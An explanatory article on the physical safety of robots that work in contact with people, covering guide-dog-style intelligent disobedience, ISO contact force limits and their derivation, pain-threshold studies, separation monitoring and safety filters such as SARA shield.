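# Safety of robots that share physical space with people and may refuse or override their commands

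## What does it mean for a robot and a person to be tightly coupled?

Some robots touch people as they work, or work close enough to touch them. They guide blind pedestrians, move the limbs of rehabilitation patients, and hand parts to factory workers. Engineers call the study of such robots physical human-robot interaction. Its oldest safety question is how to keep the robot from injuring anyone. A newer one is whether the robot should always do what the person commands. Guide dogs and their trainers have dealt with this question for nearly a century, and much of the writing on disobedient robots starts from their example.

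When a blind handler walks with a guide dog, the handler keeps track of where they are and where they are going, and the dog keeps the pair from hitting anything. At a kerb, according to *Seeing Eye Dogs* by the Seeing Eye, an American guide dog school, the handler listens to the traffic and says "forward" once it runs parallel to the crossing. The dog watches for cars that turn on red or run the light, and if one is coming it stays where it is until the road is clear. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience, and Israel Guide Dog Center's *What is intelligent disobedience* (2025) ranks it among the most essential skills a dog must master. A dog may also pull its handler away from an obstacle, and the computer scientist Reuth Mirsky, of Tufts University, notes that it then briefly takes full control of the pair's path. Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) treats staying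 put and pulling the handler away as different levels of disobedience.

A rigid handle joins a guide dog to its handler. In *Towards Robotic Companions*, which draws on interviews with 23 handlers and five trainers, Hwang, Jung and colleagues (2024) explain that the rigid handle carries the dog's movements straight to the handler's hand, so the handler feels a halt at once. The handler walks beside the dog's hindquarters, which leaves one spare step before the handler draws level with its shoulders. Some groups building robot guides have used a soft leash or an elastic rope instead, but Hwang and colleagues reject both as unsafe. They estimate that a robot needs only about 40 newtons of force to lead a user, roughly the weight of a four-kilogram bag.

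A robot and a person are *tightly coupled* when each one's movement immediately affects the other's, through contact or closeness, with little time to correct a mistake. This depends more on the situation than on the robot. For example, a delivery robot is tightly coupled to a person with a walking frame while squeezing past them in a corridor, but not when it is at the far end.

A *command* is whatever the person does to direct the robot. People direct dogs with words or hand signals, but they may direct a robot by pushing it. *Force-Compliance MPC and Robot-User CBFs for Interactive Navigation and User-Robot Safety* (2025) describes a six-legged guide robot that the user steers by applying force to it. The robot follows the general direction of the force but deviates locally to avoid obstacles that the user cannot perceive. Because the user gives commands through physical contact, they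 feel any disobedience as resistance in the arm.

A guide dog can disobey by *refusal*, not carrying out the commanded action, as when it stays at the kerb, or by *override*, doing something else instead, as when it pulls the handler aside. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* prepares new handlers for both: near a moving car the dog may stop, but it may also back up or speed up, and the handler has to notice and respond. The same distinction applies to machines. As an example of refusal, Mayol-Cuevas (2022), in *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research*, imagines a smart drill that uses floor plans to locate a pipe and stops short of it. As an example of override, Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *Intelligent Disobedience and AI Rebel Agents in Assistive Robotics*, describe a semi-autonomous wheelchair that brakes on a congested road while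 its driver keeps pressing to go on. Overriding requires more of the robot than refusing, because it has to identify a better action as well as recognize that the commanded one is bad, and then perform that action on a person who did not ask for it.

Intelligent disobedience, a term roboticists borrowed from dog trainers, means not following a command because following it would cause harm or defeat the person's own goal. Departing from a command is therefore not enough to make a robot intelligently disobedient. In *Rebellion and Obedience*, Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas (2019) tested a handheld robot that used the person's gaze to predict where a tile should go and, in one condition, deliberately put it somewhere else. The other spot was also valid, so the task hardly suffered, but the users were frustrated. Their frustration helped the experimenters, because it suggested that the robot had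 predicted correctly, but the disobedience did not serve the users' interests. Mirsky and Stone place intelligent disobedience within a wider class, "AI rebel agents", which also includes robots that disobey because they misunderstand or have ends of their own.

### Where the problem comes from

*Guide Dog Robot MELDOG* dates Tachi and Komoriya's proposal for a robot guide dog to 1975. A six-year Japanese government project began in 1977 and produced four generations of prototypes. Tachi and Komoriya already discussed a form of intelligent disobedience for avoiding obstacles.

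*The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge* (Mirsky and Stone, 2021) is the modern statement of the problem. It challenges AI researchers to build a service robot that can replace or surpass a seeing-eye dog, partly because guide dogs are in short supply. By Mirsky and Stone's figures, only about 2% of blind people work with a guide dog, and each dog takes up to two years and more than $50,000 to raise, train and place. Smart canes and phone apps can warn a user but cannot physically enforce a decision, and Mirsky and Stone wanted a guide that could make the final decision in certain hazardous situations. They proposed a five-step model of how such a robot should decide, leaving sensors and mechanics aside.

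Four years later, in a 2025 talk to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence titled *Bad AI, Good AI*, Mirsky drew three research challenges from the project: reasoning about the goals of others, choosing when to interrupt them, and "a disobedient robot acting in a tightly-coupled physical environment". Her example of the last was an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears, which suggests that the problem extends well beyond guide dogs.

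Robot guides are also in use outside the laboratory. Xinhua's *Robotic guide dogs light the way for China's visually impaired* (2026) reports on Xiaosu, a four-legged robot that guides students at a special education school in Suzhou. Dozens are available to book across the city through an app. China has roughly 17.3 million visually impaired people and only around 400 working guide dogs. Xiaosu announces obstacles and red lights aloud, which gives the handler advice. Holding back a handler who walks on regardless would be a different function.

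### Three degrees of coupling

Researchers have no standard terms for how closely a robot and a person work together. *Human-machine Symbiosis* (Inga, Ruess and colleagues, 2021) notes that "coexistence", "cooperation" and "collaboration" are used in different ways. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (Farajtabar and Charbonneau, 2024) also sorts interactions by contact: proximity without touch, contact through an object, and direct touch. For safety, it helps to distinguish roughly three degrees of coupling, based on how long the contact lasts and how much time it leaves for correcting a mistake.

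The loosest form of coupling is sharing a space. Farajtabar and Charbonneau give the example of a warehouse where robots transport the goods and people pack them. A humanoid crossing a living room also counts. The robot and the person affect each other mainly by getting in each other's way. Any contact is accidental, and a robot that detects the person early enough can slow down or stop before it happens.

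A collaborative arm, an industrial robot arm that works beside people without a fence, has occasional contact with them as part of its job, such as when it hands over a component or takes one end of a load. In both cases an object passes the force between them, but a load that both are holding couples them tightly until they let go. If the arm drops its end, the worker's back takes the extra weight. Humanoids can move between degrees of coupling. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025) classifies interactions between a humanoid and a person by whether the contact is direct or goes through an object, and by how far the robot is engaged, from assistance through cooperation to collaboration. One humanoid could pass through several of those classes in a single errand, walking past someone, handing over a box and then steadying an elbow, and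 limits that suit walking past someone may not suit steadying their elbow.

In continuous joining, the person and the machine stay in contact throughout the task, as with exoskeletons, harnesses and powered hand tools. Inga and colleagues observe that when physical interaction is tight and ongoing, the person's behaviour and the machine's depend on each other. In an exoskeleton, their goals and effort become entangled. Stolzenwald makes the same point about handheld robots, where the partners work together instead of taking turns. Within this group, it matters whether the person can get free. Anyone can let go of a drill or a harness handle, but an exoskeleton has to be unstrapped, which doesn't help someone in the middle of a step.

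### How this differs from refusal by a chatbot

When a robot and a person are tightly coupled, a refusal by the robot can have physical effects before the person has time to respond in words. The force of a collision, for example, can peak within a small fraction of a second. When a chatbot refuses a request, the user can argue, rephrase or give up, and nothing physical happens in the meantime.

A guide dog that stops cannot explain why. Handlers told Hwang and colleagues that they then feel around with a foot or hand, and that if they find no reason for the stop, they may decide to go on. The interviews include accounts of a trip off a kerb and a fall into a swimming pool. One trainer recalled a former client who died in the subway after telling her dog to board a train that was not there. These recollections don't show how often such accidents happen, but they do show that a correct refusal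 can fail to protect someone who does not understand it. A robot could give its reason aloud, which is an advantage over the dog wherever the hazard leaves enough time for speech.

Sometimes the person is right to overrule a refusal. A handler who grew up in New York told the same researchers that she urges her dog along stretches of subway platform that it treats as unsafe, because posts and crowds leave no other way through. Doing the same with a robot is *human override*, which means forcing it to comply, or to stop, after it has refused or acted on its own judgement. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) assumes that any machine able to refuse also has a chain of command through which the user can overrule it. Mirsky and Stone want their robot to hold out against "hop up", the usual order to a stalled guide dog, when a car is coming. It is hard to give the user full power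 to overrule the robot and still have the robot hold out against a dangerous order.

A robot that refuses to move can still physically affect a person, for example by blocking their path or bearing their weight. A guide that stops halfway across a road leaves its handler in traffic, so Guide Dogs for the Blind teaches handlers that after a scare in the middle of a street, they may let the dog continue to the far side. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) mathematically models a human leader and a follower who can see the hazards. It describes "safety traps", in which the pair avoids harm indefinitely but never reaches the goal, and warns that in a changing street the trap can itself become dangerous.

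Guide dogs and their handlers also adapt to each other. Dogs learn regular routes, and their handlers stop giving directions on them. Two handlers in Hwang and colleagues' study ended up at their usual grocery shop when they had meant to go elsewhere. Handlers also retrain their dogs. One taught her dog to stop only for obstacles at least two inches high, while another's dog stops at every crack in the pavement. A woman nine days into work with her seventh dog said she did not yet trust it with her life, as she had trusted the earlier ones. If robots and their users adapt in the same way, a test on the first day is a poor guide to how the pair will behave after six months, when the robot has new habits and the person has stopped checking.

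### Two tasks and two layers

Keeping a person safe in these conditions requires both limiting the physical harm any action can cause and deciding whether to follow a command. Mirsky and Stone illustrate the distinction with a smart wheelchair that will not let its user hit a wall. They consider this useful but do not count it as intelligent disobedience, because the wheelchair does not reason about where the user is trying to go.

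A robot can do well at either task and fail at the other. A guide robot might use only gentle force but lead its handler in front of a bus. Or it might be right to stop the handler from stepping in front of the bus but pull so hard that the handler falls. When Mirsky and Stone ask for "a reasonable amount of force" to stop a handler, the phrase covers both tasks. How much force a body can bear can be measured, and it doesn't depend on who is right about the bus. Whether to use force at all depends on what the handler wants and knows.

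Inga and colleagues also divide the work by speed. A slow decision level determines the next subtask, and a fast action level determines the forces that carry it out. The researchers draw on studies of human movement, where goal-directed actions unfold over seconds and fast reactions over milliseconds.

For example, when a guide robot is at the kerb, its slow layer combines the camera picture with the route, calculates that "forward" would take the handler into the path of a car, and selects "hold still". This may take a second. The fast layer turns "hold still" into torques at the leg joints, corrects them many times a second, and resists or yields as the handler leans on the harness. Refusal is a yes-or-no decision in the slow layer, but in the fast layer it is an amount of force that rises and falls with the handler's pull. Inga and colleagues make the related point that autonomy can change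 in steps at the decision level but needs a continuous scale at the action level.

Limits on force and speed therefore belong in the fast layer, or in something that runs as quickly, because they have to hold even when the slow layer is late or wrong. Not every design makes these limits absolute. The planner in *Force-Compliance MPC* has safety constraints for both the robot and its user, and prioritizes the user's when the two conflict. But these constraints are soft, which means the planner can violate them by accepting a penalty.

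The fast layer is limited by how little information it has. It can detect a tug on the handle, but only the slow layer has the context to tell whether the tug is a command or a stumble. Inga and colleagues therefore send information up from the action level as well as down to it. They also describe the person as having the same two levels as the machine. A handler who has decided to wait at the kerb may still lurch forward when someone bumps into them, and the robot has to respond to the lurch before either of them has time to decide anything.

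## How hard may a robot hit or press a person?

A robot's fast layer needs a force limit to enforce. For factory robots, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets that limit. Its rules describe four ways for a robot and a person to work together without a fence. In one of them, speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops before the person can reach it. Another, *power and force limiting*, is the only one that allows for a collision. The robot may touch or even hit the person, as long as the force and pressure on the body stay below set limits.

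ISO first published the limits in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct how engineers turn them into limits on a robot's speed. They note that ISO has since copied the limits unchanged into Annex M of ISO 10218-2:2025, its revised standard for industrial robot applications.

The 2025 revision changed the meaning of "collaborative", which now describes only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece, task and surroundings. Manufacturers sell collaborative robots, or cobots, and a buyer could easily conclude that such a robot is safe anywhere. But an arm that passes when moving foam blocks across an open bench might fail at the same speed with a screwdriver in its gripper or a wall behind the worker. The companion standard for the arm alone, ISO 10218-1:2025, now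 includes a test of the maximum force that some robots can exert, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. Whoever installs the robot still has to work out what that force would do to a person in that place.

The limits depend on the body region and the type of contact. *Transient contact* is an impact shorter than half a second from which the person can recoil. *Quasi-static contact* is a sustained press or clamp, as when a gripper pins a hand to a table. For most of the body, ISO allows twice as much force in transient contact as in quasi-static contact, but not for the skull, forehead and face. It also limits pressure, because the same force hurts more when it acts on a smaller area.

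### From a force to a speed

A robot can measure the force of a contact only after the contact has begun, so engineers convert the force limit into a maximum speed that the robot must keep to beforehand. They model the contact as two masses joined by a spring. One mass is the robot's *effective mass*, m_R, which is its apparent mass at the point and in the direction of contact. The other is the effective mass of the body part, m_H. The spring, with stiffness k, represents the soft tissue between them.

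Suppose the robot arrives at speed v and the body part is at rest. At first all the energy is in the robot:

initial energy = ½ × m_R × v²

As the tissue compresses, it slows the robot and speeds up the body part. Compression is greatest when both are moving at the same speed, and so is the force. Total momentum does not change during the collision, which gives the speed they share at that moment:

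shared speed = m_R × v / (m_R + m_H)

Moving together at that speed, the two masses have less kinetic energy than the robot had alone. The difference has gone into the tissue:

energy in the tissue = ½ × m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) × v²

A spring under a force F stores an energy of F²/(2k). The tissue therefore stays within its force limit, F_max, as long as

½ × m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H) × v² ≤ F_max² / (2k)

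Solving for v gives the highest permissible speed:

v_max = F_max / √(k × μ), where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ, called the reduced mass, is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. When a heavy robot hits a free hand, μ is close to the mass of the hand. Making the robot even heavier hardly raises the peak force, because the hand gets knocked out of the way. A pinned hand cannot move away, so it behaves as if it were infinitely heavy. In that case μ is the robot's own mass, and all of the robot's energy goes into the tissue.

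ISO derived its limit by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues get the same limit without that assumption, because the force peaks before any bounce.

### A free hand and a pinned hand

This example uses a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg. ISO models the hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, and sets force limits of 280 newtons for transient contact and 140 newtons for quasi-static contact. The hand speeds that Zanella and colleagues publish fit the same mass and stiffness, but only with force limits of 400 and 200 newtons, possibly because they started from the pressure limits. Speed is proportional to force in the formula, so their force limits would raise both of the permitted speeds below by about 43%.

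If the hand is free, the reduced mass is 0.57 kg and the tissue can store 0.52 joules before the force reaches 280 newtons. The robot may therefore move at about 1.4 metres per second, roughly walking pace. If the hand is pinned, the tissue can store only 0.13 joules before the force reaches 140 newtons, and the mass in the formula is the robot's full 10 kg, which lowers the permissible speed to about 0.16 metres per second. Halving the force limit cuts the speed by a factor of two, and the hand's inability to recoil cuts it by a further factor of about four.

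Treating a hand as free to move when it is flat against a table would be a serious mistake. At 1.4 metres per second, the robot carries about 9 joules of kinetic energy, of which a free hand absorbs about half a joule. If the hand were flat against a table, the force would peak at nearly 1,200 newtons.

ISO's method does not fully account for clamping. Zanella and colleagues point out that it lowers the force limit for a clamped body part but keeps the ordinary body mass in the formula, as though the part could still recoil. In the example, the method would permit a speed of 0.68 metres per second. A 10 kg robot pinning a hand at that speed would exert almost 600 newtons, more than four times the limit. Zanella and colleagues recommend treating the body part as immovable wherever it could get trapped.

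The model also shows how little time there is to react. A mass on a spring reaches full compression after a quarter of an oscillation, so the time to peak force is

t = (π/2) × √(μ/k)

When a robot hits a free hand, the force peaks after about 4 milliseconds. People take about 150 milliseconds to react to a touch, so they can't pull away in time. Collision detection does not help much either. A robot that checks for contact a thousand times a second would get about four readings before the peak, and to stop 10 kg within that time it would have to brake with an average force of about 3,000 newtons. Protecting the person therefore depends on limiting the robot's speed before contact.

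The force of a collision takes slightly longer to peak on softer parts of the body. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, swung a 13 kg pendulum at volunteers' shoulder muscles and thighs, and the force took between 28 and 41 milliseconds on average to peak. That is still too fast for a person to react. A graph in Zanella and colleagues' paper shows the force peaking after 0.6 seconds, but it doesn't show that a person would have time to step back, because it was drawn for an illustrative spring 15,000 times softer than the one ISO uses to represent a hand.

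Detection matters more when the robot traps someone. At 0.16 metres per second, the force on a pinned hand takes about 18 milliseconds to peak, and braking the robot within that time takes less than 100 newtons of force. The two-mass model leaves out the motors. If they keep driving after contact, the force on the hand can keep rising until the controller intervenes. Even a prompt stop may leave the hand stuck, so the robot also needs a way to back off or let the person push it away.

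### Where the limits come from

The pressure limits come from a study at the University of Mainz, where researchers slowly pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, who signalled when the pressure began to hurt. The force limits have a weaker basis. ISO estimated them from published literature and regards them as preliminary, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022).

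Behrens and colleagues set out to replace them. They tested 112 people of working age at 28 points on the body, though no volunteer took every test. For pressing, an experimenter turned a crank that pushed a probe into the skin. For blows, the team swung a pendulum at increasing speeds, in small steps, until the volunteer said "stop". The volunteers wore sleep masks, and headphones playing nature sounds, so that they would not tense up before the impact. None of them suffered even a slight injury.

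Behrens and colleagues propose limits for the hand that are close to ISO's. Theirs range from 120 to 160 newtons for pressing and from 250 to 390 newtons for a blow, depending on the spot. Their limit for a blow to the back of the hand is 250 newtons, a little below ISO's 280. ISO's practice of doubling the limit for brief contact also looks reasonable on average, since blunt blows needed 1.8 times as much force as blunt presses to cause pain. But the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 across the body, so at some points doubling allows far too much force.

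The disagreement is much wider for the larger muscles. Han and colleagues also measured pain from blows in 37 men aged 19 to 32. They left the arm and leg free to move, and compared a rounded surface with an edge like that of a robot's housing.

| Proposed force limit for a brief blow | Shoulder muscle | Thigh |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/TS 15066 | 300 N | 440 N |
| Han and colleagues, rounded surface | 272 N | 311 N |
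| Han and colleagues, edge | 168 N | 255 N |
| Behrens and colleagues | 115 N | 204 N |

Part of the gap between the two studies must come from their methods. Behrens and colleagues strapped the limb in place, struck it with a foam disc 3 cm across and included women. Even so, pain began below ISO's limit at both points in both studies, and the edge caused pain at much lower forces than the rounded surface.

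The pressure limits have a different problem. Behrens and colleagues repeated the slow-pressing experiment on 11 people with the same type of probe as the Mainz team, and the Mainz pressures were nearly three times as high as theirs on average. The gap was largest at the abdomen, where the Mainz team measured 335 newtons per square centimetre and Behrens and colleagues measured 49. Behrens and colleagues also found the Mainz results inconsistent, because a pressure that high on soft tissue would imply a total force of roughly 335 newtons, yet the Mainz team reported 36.

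Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, but a third study also suggests that the Mainz pressures are too high. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men aged 20 to 50 at 15 points. They pressed the probe in at one millimetre per second, although the title refers to collisions. Their volunteers were to stop at 4 or 5 on a ten-point pain scale, which the researchers described as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door, whereas those of Behrens and colleagues stopped at the first slight pain. Even so, the pressures in the Korean study were on average only about 20% higher. If the Mainz pressures are too high, so are the limits that ISO derived from them.

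### What the limits promise

A robot that stays within the limits can still hurt people. ISO's pressure limits correspond to the 75th percentile of measured pain thresholds, at which three quarters of the volunteers have already felt pain. Behrens and colleagues follow the same convention, as do Han and colleagues. The limits are therefore better understood as a guard against injury, and they rely on injury taking more force than pain does.

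Some evidence suggests that pain begins at a lower force than injury. Park and colleagues photographed the skin after each of 4,050 presses. They found dents after 44% of them and redness after 31%, but only four scratches, and no mark lasted until the next day. Behrens and colleagues cite early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the force at which pain begins. They add that only one pilot study had examined the onset of injury in several people.

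Some researchers want to use part of this margin to let robots work faster. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pressed 29 points on the bodies of 40 men in their twenties until the pain became unbearable, hoping to find limits less restrictive than pain onset. Behrens and colleagues also call for a debate about whether standards should take injury onset into account. The argument is that limits based on pain slow robots down, and that a robot doesn't protect anyone if it is too slow to be useful. But the margin also protects people more fragile than the volunteers, and nobody has measured how much of it they need.

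Volunteers had to be healthy. Lucas, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain*, excluded people with clotting disorders, who are among those most likely to bruise. Han and colleagues excluded people with diabetes, which can dull sensation so that people are injured without feeling pain. None of these studies tested children, and Behrens and colleagues accepted no one older than 67. Four of the studies tested only men. Behrens and colleagues fitted a model to their data in which a man's pain threshold for a blunt blow to the shoulder muscle is about 1.7 times a woman's, and they calculated their proposed limits for a workforce that is 70% male.

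The doctors advising Behrens and colleagues ruled out tests on the neck muscle, because a blow there might affect nerves that control vital functions. The proposed neck limit is therefore only an estimate, 1.2 times the value for the temple.

Sharp objects weaken the link between pain and injury further. A force of 140 newtons exerts a pressure of 140 newtons per square centimetre through a flat surface of one square centimetre, but 2,800 through a screwdriver tip a twentieth of that size. ISO/TS 15066 does not allow sharp shapes on a collaborative robot's surface, but the robot may have to hold a sharp tool or workpiece, and a force limit suited to the robot's bare arm would not protect people from it.

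The effect of larger surfaces is less clear. Zanella and colleagues reason that if pressure causes the pain, doubling the contact area allows twice the force and therefore twice the speed. Lucas and colleagues tested three square probes, with sides of 7, 14 and 24 millimetres, on the arms and hands of 11 men. At all six points tested, the medium probe needed the most force to cause pain. Just above the elbow, the averages were 20 newtons for the small probe, 64 for the medium and 32 for the large. The large probe has nearly three times the area of the medium one, so if pain depended only on pressure, it would have needed nearly three times the force rather than half.

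Lucas and colleagues suspect that the cause is a shift from loading the skin to loading deeper tissue, but they have not established this. The study was small, and the experimenter turned the crank by hand and knew which probe was in use. Still, the pattern held at every point they tested. Until someone explains it, designers have little reason to trust a rule that lets a robot move faster just because it is broader.

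### How heavy is a robot?

The speed limit also depends on the robot's effective mass, which is harder to determine than its weight. ISO estimates it as the mass of the load plus half the mass of the moving parts. By this rule, an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and an empty gripper has an effective mass of 10 kg.

The true figure changes with the arm's posture and the direction in which it moves. A door is a simple example. Someone struck by its swinging edge feels only about a third of its mass, but someone who pushes the edge straight towards the hinges is pushing against the wall. In the same way, an arm that is nearly straight can present a much larger mass along its length than sideways. Engineers calculate the effective mass in a direction u as

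m_u = 1 / (uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u)

Here M describes how the arm's mass resists acceleration at each joint, and J converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. Both change as the arm moves.

Zanella and colleagues compared the two methods for the Franka Emika Panda, a lightweight arm whose effective mass is 5.5 kg by ISO's rule. On average, the rule was too cautious, limiting speeds to between 56% and 90% of those calculated from the arm's actual posture and direction, depending on the body region. But the rule is dangerous whenever the true effective mass is higher than ISO's estimate, because it then permits too much speed.

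An older rule limits industrial robots to 0.25 metres per second while someone programs them by hand at close range. That speed is safe for contact with a free hand, where the force peaks at around 53 newtons however heavy the robot, but a heavy robot can exert far more force on a pinned hand. A robot with an effective mass of 10 kg would reach 217 newtons, and one of 100 kg would reach 685. Only a robot with an effective mass below about 4.2 kg would stay within 140 newtons. Even without clamping, 0.25 metres per second can be too fast for the face, where Zanella and colleagues calculate an average limit of 0.22 metres per second for the lightweight Panda.

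### What caution costs

A robot could often move quite fast if its speed limit were based on its actual effective mass, the body part it was about to touch and whether that part could recoil. Zanella and colleagues put the average limit for the Panda at 2.2 metres per second for a free hand and 1.5 for a chest. If the designer instead uses ISO's mass estimate and assumes that the body part might get trapped, the limit falls to about 0.3 metres per second for the hand and 0.4 for the chest, which are 14% and 27% of the earlier limits.

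Most installations cannot distinguish a person's hand from their face, so the robot's speed has to be limited as if it could hit the face. The Panda's limit is then 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if clamping is possible. For most of the body, this is less than a tenth of the speed that would be safe with full information.

This is a strong commercial argument for better sensing, but it makes the safety case depend on that sensing. A robot that always moves at 0.10 metres per second is safe even if its cameras fail, whereas one that speeds up when its cameras show an arm in open space is only as safe as that judgement is reliable. The earlier example shows what happens when a hand judged to be free is actually against a table. Zanella and colleagues acknowledge that the technology is not yet mature or reliable enough for most factories, and that many smaller firms prefer a simple system with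 fixed limits.

### Children, frail people and homes

These imperfect limits are meant only for workplaces. ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) does not cover medical or consumer uses, service robots the public can access, or aids for physically impaired people. It also excludes hazards that arise when members of the public or non-working adults have access to an industrial robot. A robot guide for a blind pedestrian falls outside the standard for more than one of these reasons.

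The standard that applies to most such robots is ISO 13482, which was published in 2014 and covers personal care robots. ISO is revising it to cover service robots more generally, including stationary, mobile and wearable ones, but not toys or medical devices. ISO registered the final text of the revision for formal approval on 24 July 2025 and still listed it in the approval phase in June 2026.

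The draft that ISO (2024) put to a vote covers collisions and physical contact during interaction, but none of its annexes is a table of contact limits for different parts of the body. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticizes the revision for lacking binding compliance criteria and test methods for the hazards that arise between robot and person. Lee adds that older adults, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. The draft does mention them in a footnote to two of the standards it relies on, one about how fast people approach machinery and one about body dimensions. The footnote tells designers to consider whether the data suit the robot's users, "especially for elderly people and children".

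Factory limits do not transfer easily to home robots. An arm passing at the height of an adult's abdomen may be level with a child's face. For the Panda, Zanella and colleagues calculate average speed limits of 1.7 metres per second for the abdomen and 0.22 for the face, and even the lower figure is based on data from adults. ISO has begun work on a standard for requirements common to industrial and service robots. According to the early draft that ISO listed in April 2026, people of any age or ability may use service robots, but the measurements needed to set limits for all of them are still missing.

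The limits on transient and quasi-static contact cover a blow or a clamp, but a robot that stays in contact with a person can do harm without ever exceeding them. An exoskeleton, for example, can harm its wearer by pressing on the same patch of skin for hours or repeatedly straining a knee. Zanella and colleagues note that existing standards pay little attention to sustained contact of this kind, including physical guidance and carrying a load together. The draft of ISO 13482 partly fills this gap for wearable robots. It has separate clauses on assistive forces, on assistance that takes a joint beyond its range of motion, and on movements out of step with the wearer's. It also defines a class of low-power wearable robots, which the wearer can overpower.

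A push too weak to hurt can still knock over a frail, unsteady person, and the fall may injure them more than the contact does. A limit based on pain at the point of contact does not protect against such falls.

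## How can a robot's actions be checked before it moves?

Speed and separation monitoring, the cautious way to keep a robot within its contact limits, aims to prevent a moving robot from touching anyone. A more permissive way is to check each movement just before the robot makes it and block only those that could cause harm.

### Keeping enough distance to stop

Under speed and separation monitoring, a moving robot must stay far enough from a person to stop before the two could meet. Engineers call the minimum the protective distance. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a review of how to make robots and other physical AI systems trustworthy, calculates it as a sum:

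protective distance = person's travel + robot's travel before it reacts + robot's braking distance + margins

The person may keep walking until the robot has stopped, so the distance they travel is counted over both the robot's reaction time and its braking time. The margins allow for errors in the measured positions and for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it.

Suppose that a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 to brake, and the margins add up to 0.2 metres. The protective distance is then about 1.1 metres:

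| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel before it reacts | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's braking distance | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| Margins | | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 1.09 m |

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the distance, so the best way to shorten it is to stop the robot sooner. At half the speed, the robot would brake in half the time, and the distance would fall to about 0.7 metres. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres, because the person and the robot both keep moving at full speed. Reaction time includes the time an AI model takes to interpret a camera image, so a robot with a slower model needs more floor space.

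The review gives a hypothetical example of a workstation with only 1.5 metres to spare. Its robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. At 1 metre per second, the robot would need 1.9 metres. By the same formula, 1.5 metres would be enough if it slowed to about 0.7 metres per second.

The figure of 1.6 metres per second is the walking speed given in ISO 13855, the standard on how fast people approach machinery. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the standard uses 2 metres per second for a reaching hand or arm, which would raise the distance in the first example from 1.09 to 1.25 metres.

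*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes factory cells in which a laser scanner monitors a protective field around the robot and a wider warning field around that. The robot runs at full speed while both fields are empty, slows steadily as someone crosses the warning field, and stops when they enter the protective field. This method depends on knowing how quickly the robot actually stops, so ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the 2025 standard for the robot itself, has a binding annex on measuring stopping time and distance. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) add in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* that the companion standard now also requires the instruction handbook to include stopping distances.

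This works well for a robot that stacks boxes while people occasionally walk by. But it prevents a robot from handing people tools or steadying them on the stairs, because the robot has to stand still whenever anyone is close enough for it to help.

### Safety filters

To keep moving near people, a robot needs to have its intended actions checked. A *safety filter* is a fast, separate program that checks each one and replaces it if it could break a safety limit. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the filter into three parts: a monitor that decides whether a proposed action is safe, a fallback controller that can always keep the robot safe, and an intervention rule that determines what happens when a proposed action fails the check.

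The proposals can come from a conventional planner, a learned model or a person with a joystick. None of these needs to be trustworthy, because every command must pass the filter before it reaches the motors. This protects people more strongly than training a robot to keep its distance. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* points out that penalizing a learned model for getting too close discourages it from doing so on average, but that it may still do so in an unfamiliar situation. A working filter blocks the movement even if nothing similar came up in training.

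Filters differ mainly in how they intervene. Some, such as SARA shield, switch to the fallback as soon as a proposed command fails the check. Wang and colleagues note that this restricts the robot least in principle, but can make it jerk back and forth if the planner keeps driving it towards the limit. Other filters, usually built with control barrier functions, make the smallest change to the command that keeps the robot safe, which gives smoother motion.

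### One control cycle of SARA shield

*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents SARA shield, a filter for robot arms developed at the Technical University of Munich. The filter allows contact as long as it is gentle enough. On a real arm, each cycle took 6 milliseconds.

For example, an arm might be carrying a part across a table while a worker reaches for a screw. The planner proposes a destination, and the shield calculates the *intended step*, which is the arm's movement over the next 6 milliseconds. It then adds a *failsafe path*, on which the arm brakes to a stop along the route it was already following, so that an emergency stop does not swing it somewhere unexpected. The shield checks the step and the failsafe path together.

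Next the shield calculates two *reachable sets*, one for the robot and one for the person, which contain all the positions and speeds each could have before the arm stops. For the person, it takes the measured position of each body part, allows for measurement error and delay, and assumes that the part could move in any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second, without predicting what the worker will do. If the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, the worker's hand could be anywhere within 32 centimetres of where it is now. The arm's set is much smaller because its path is known apart from small tracking errors.

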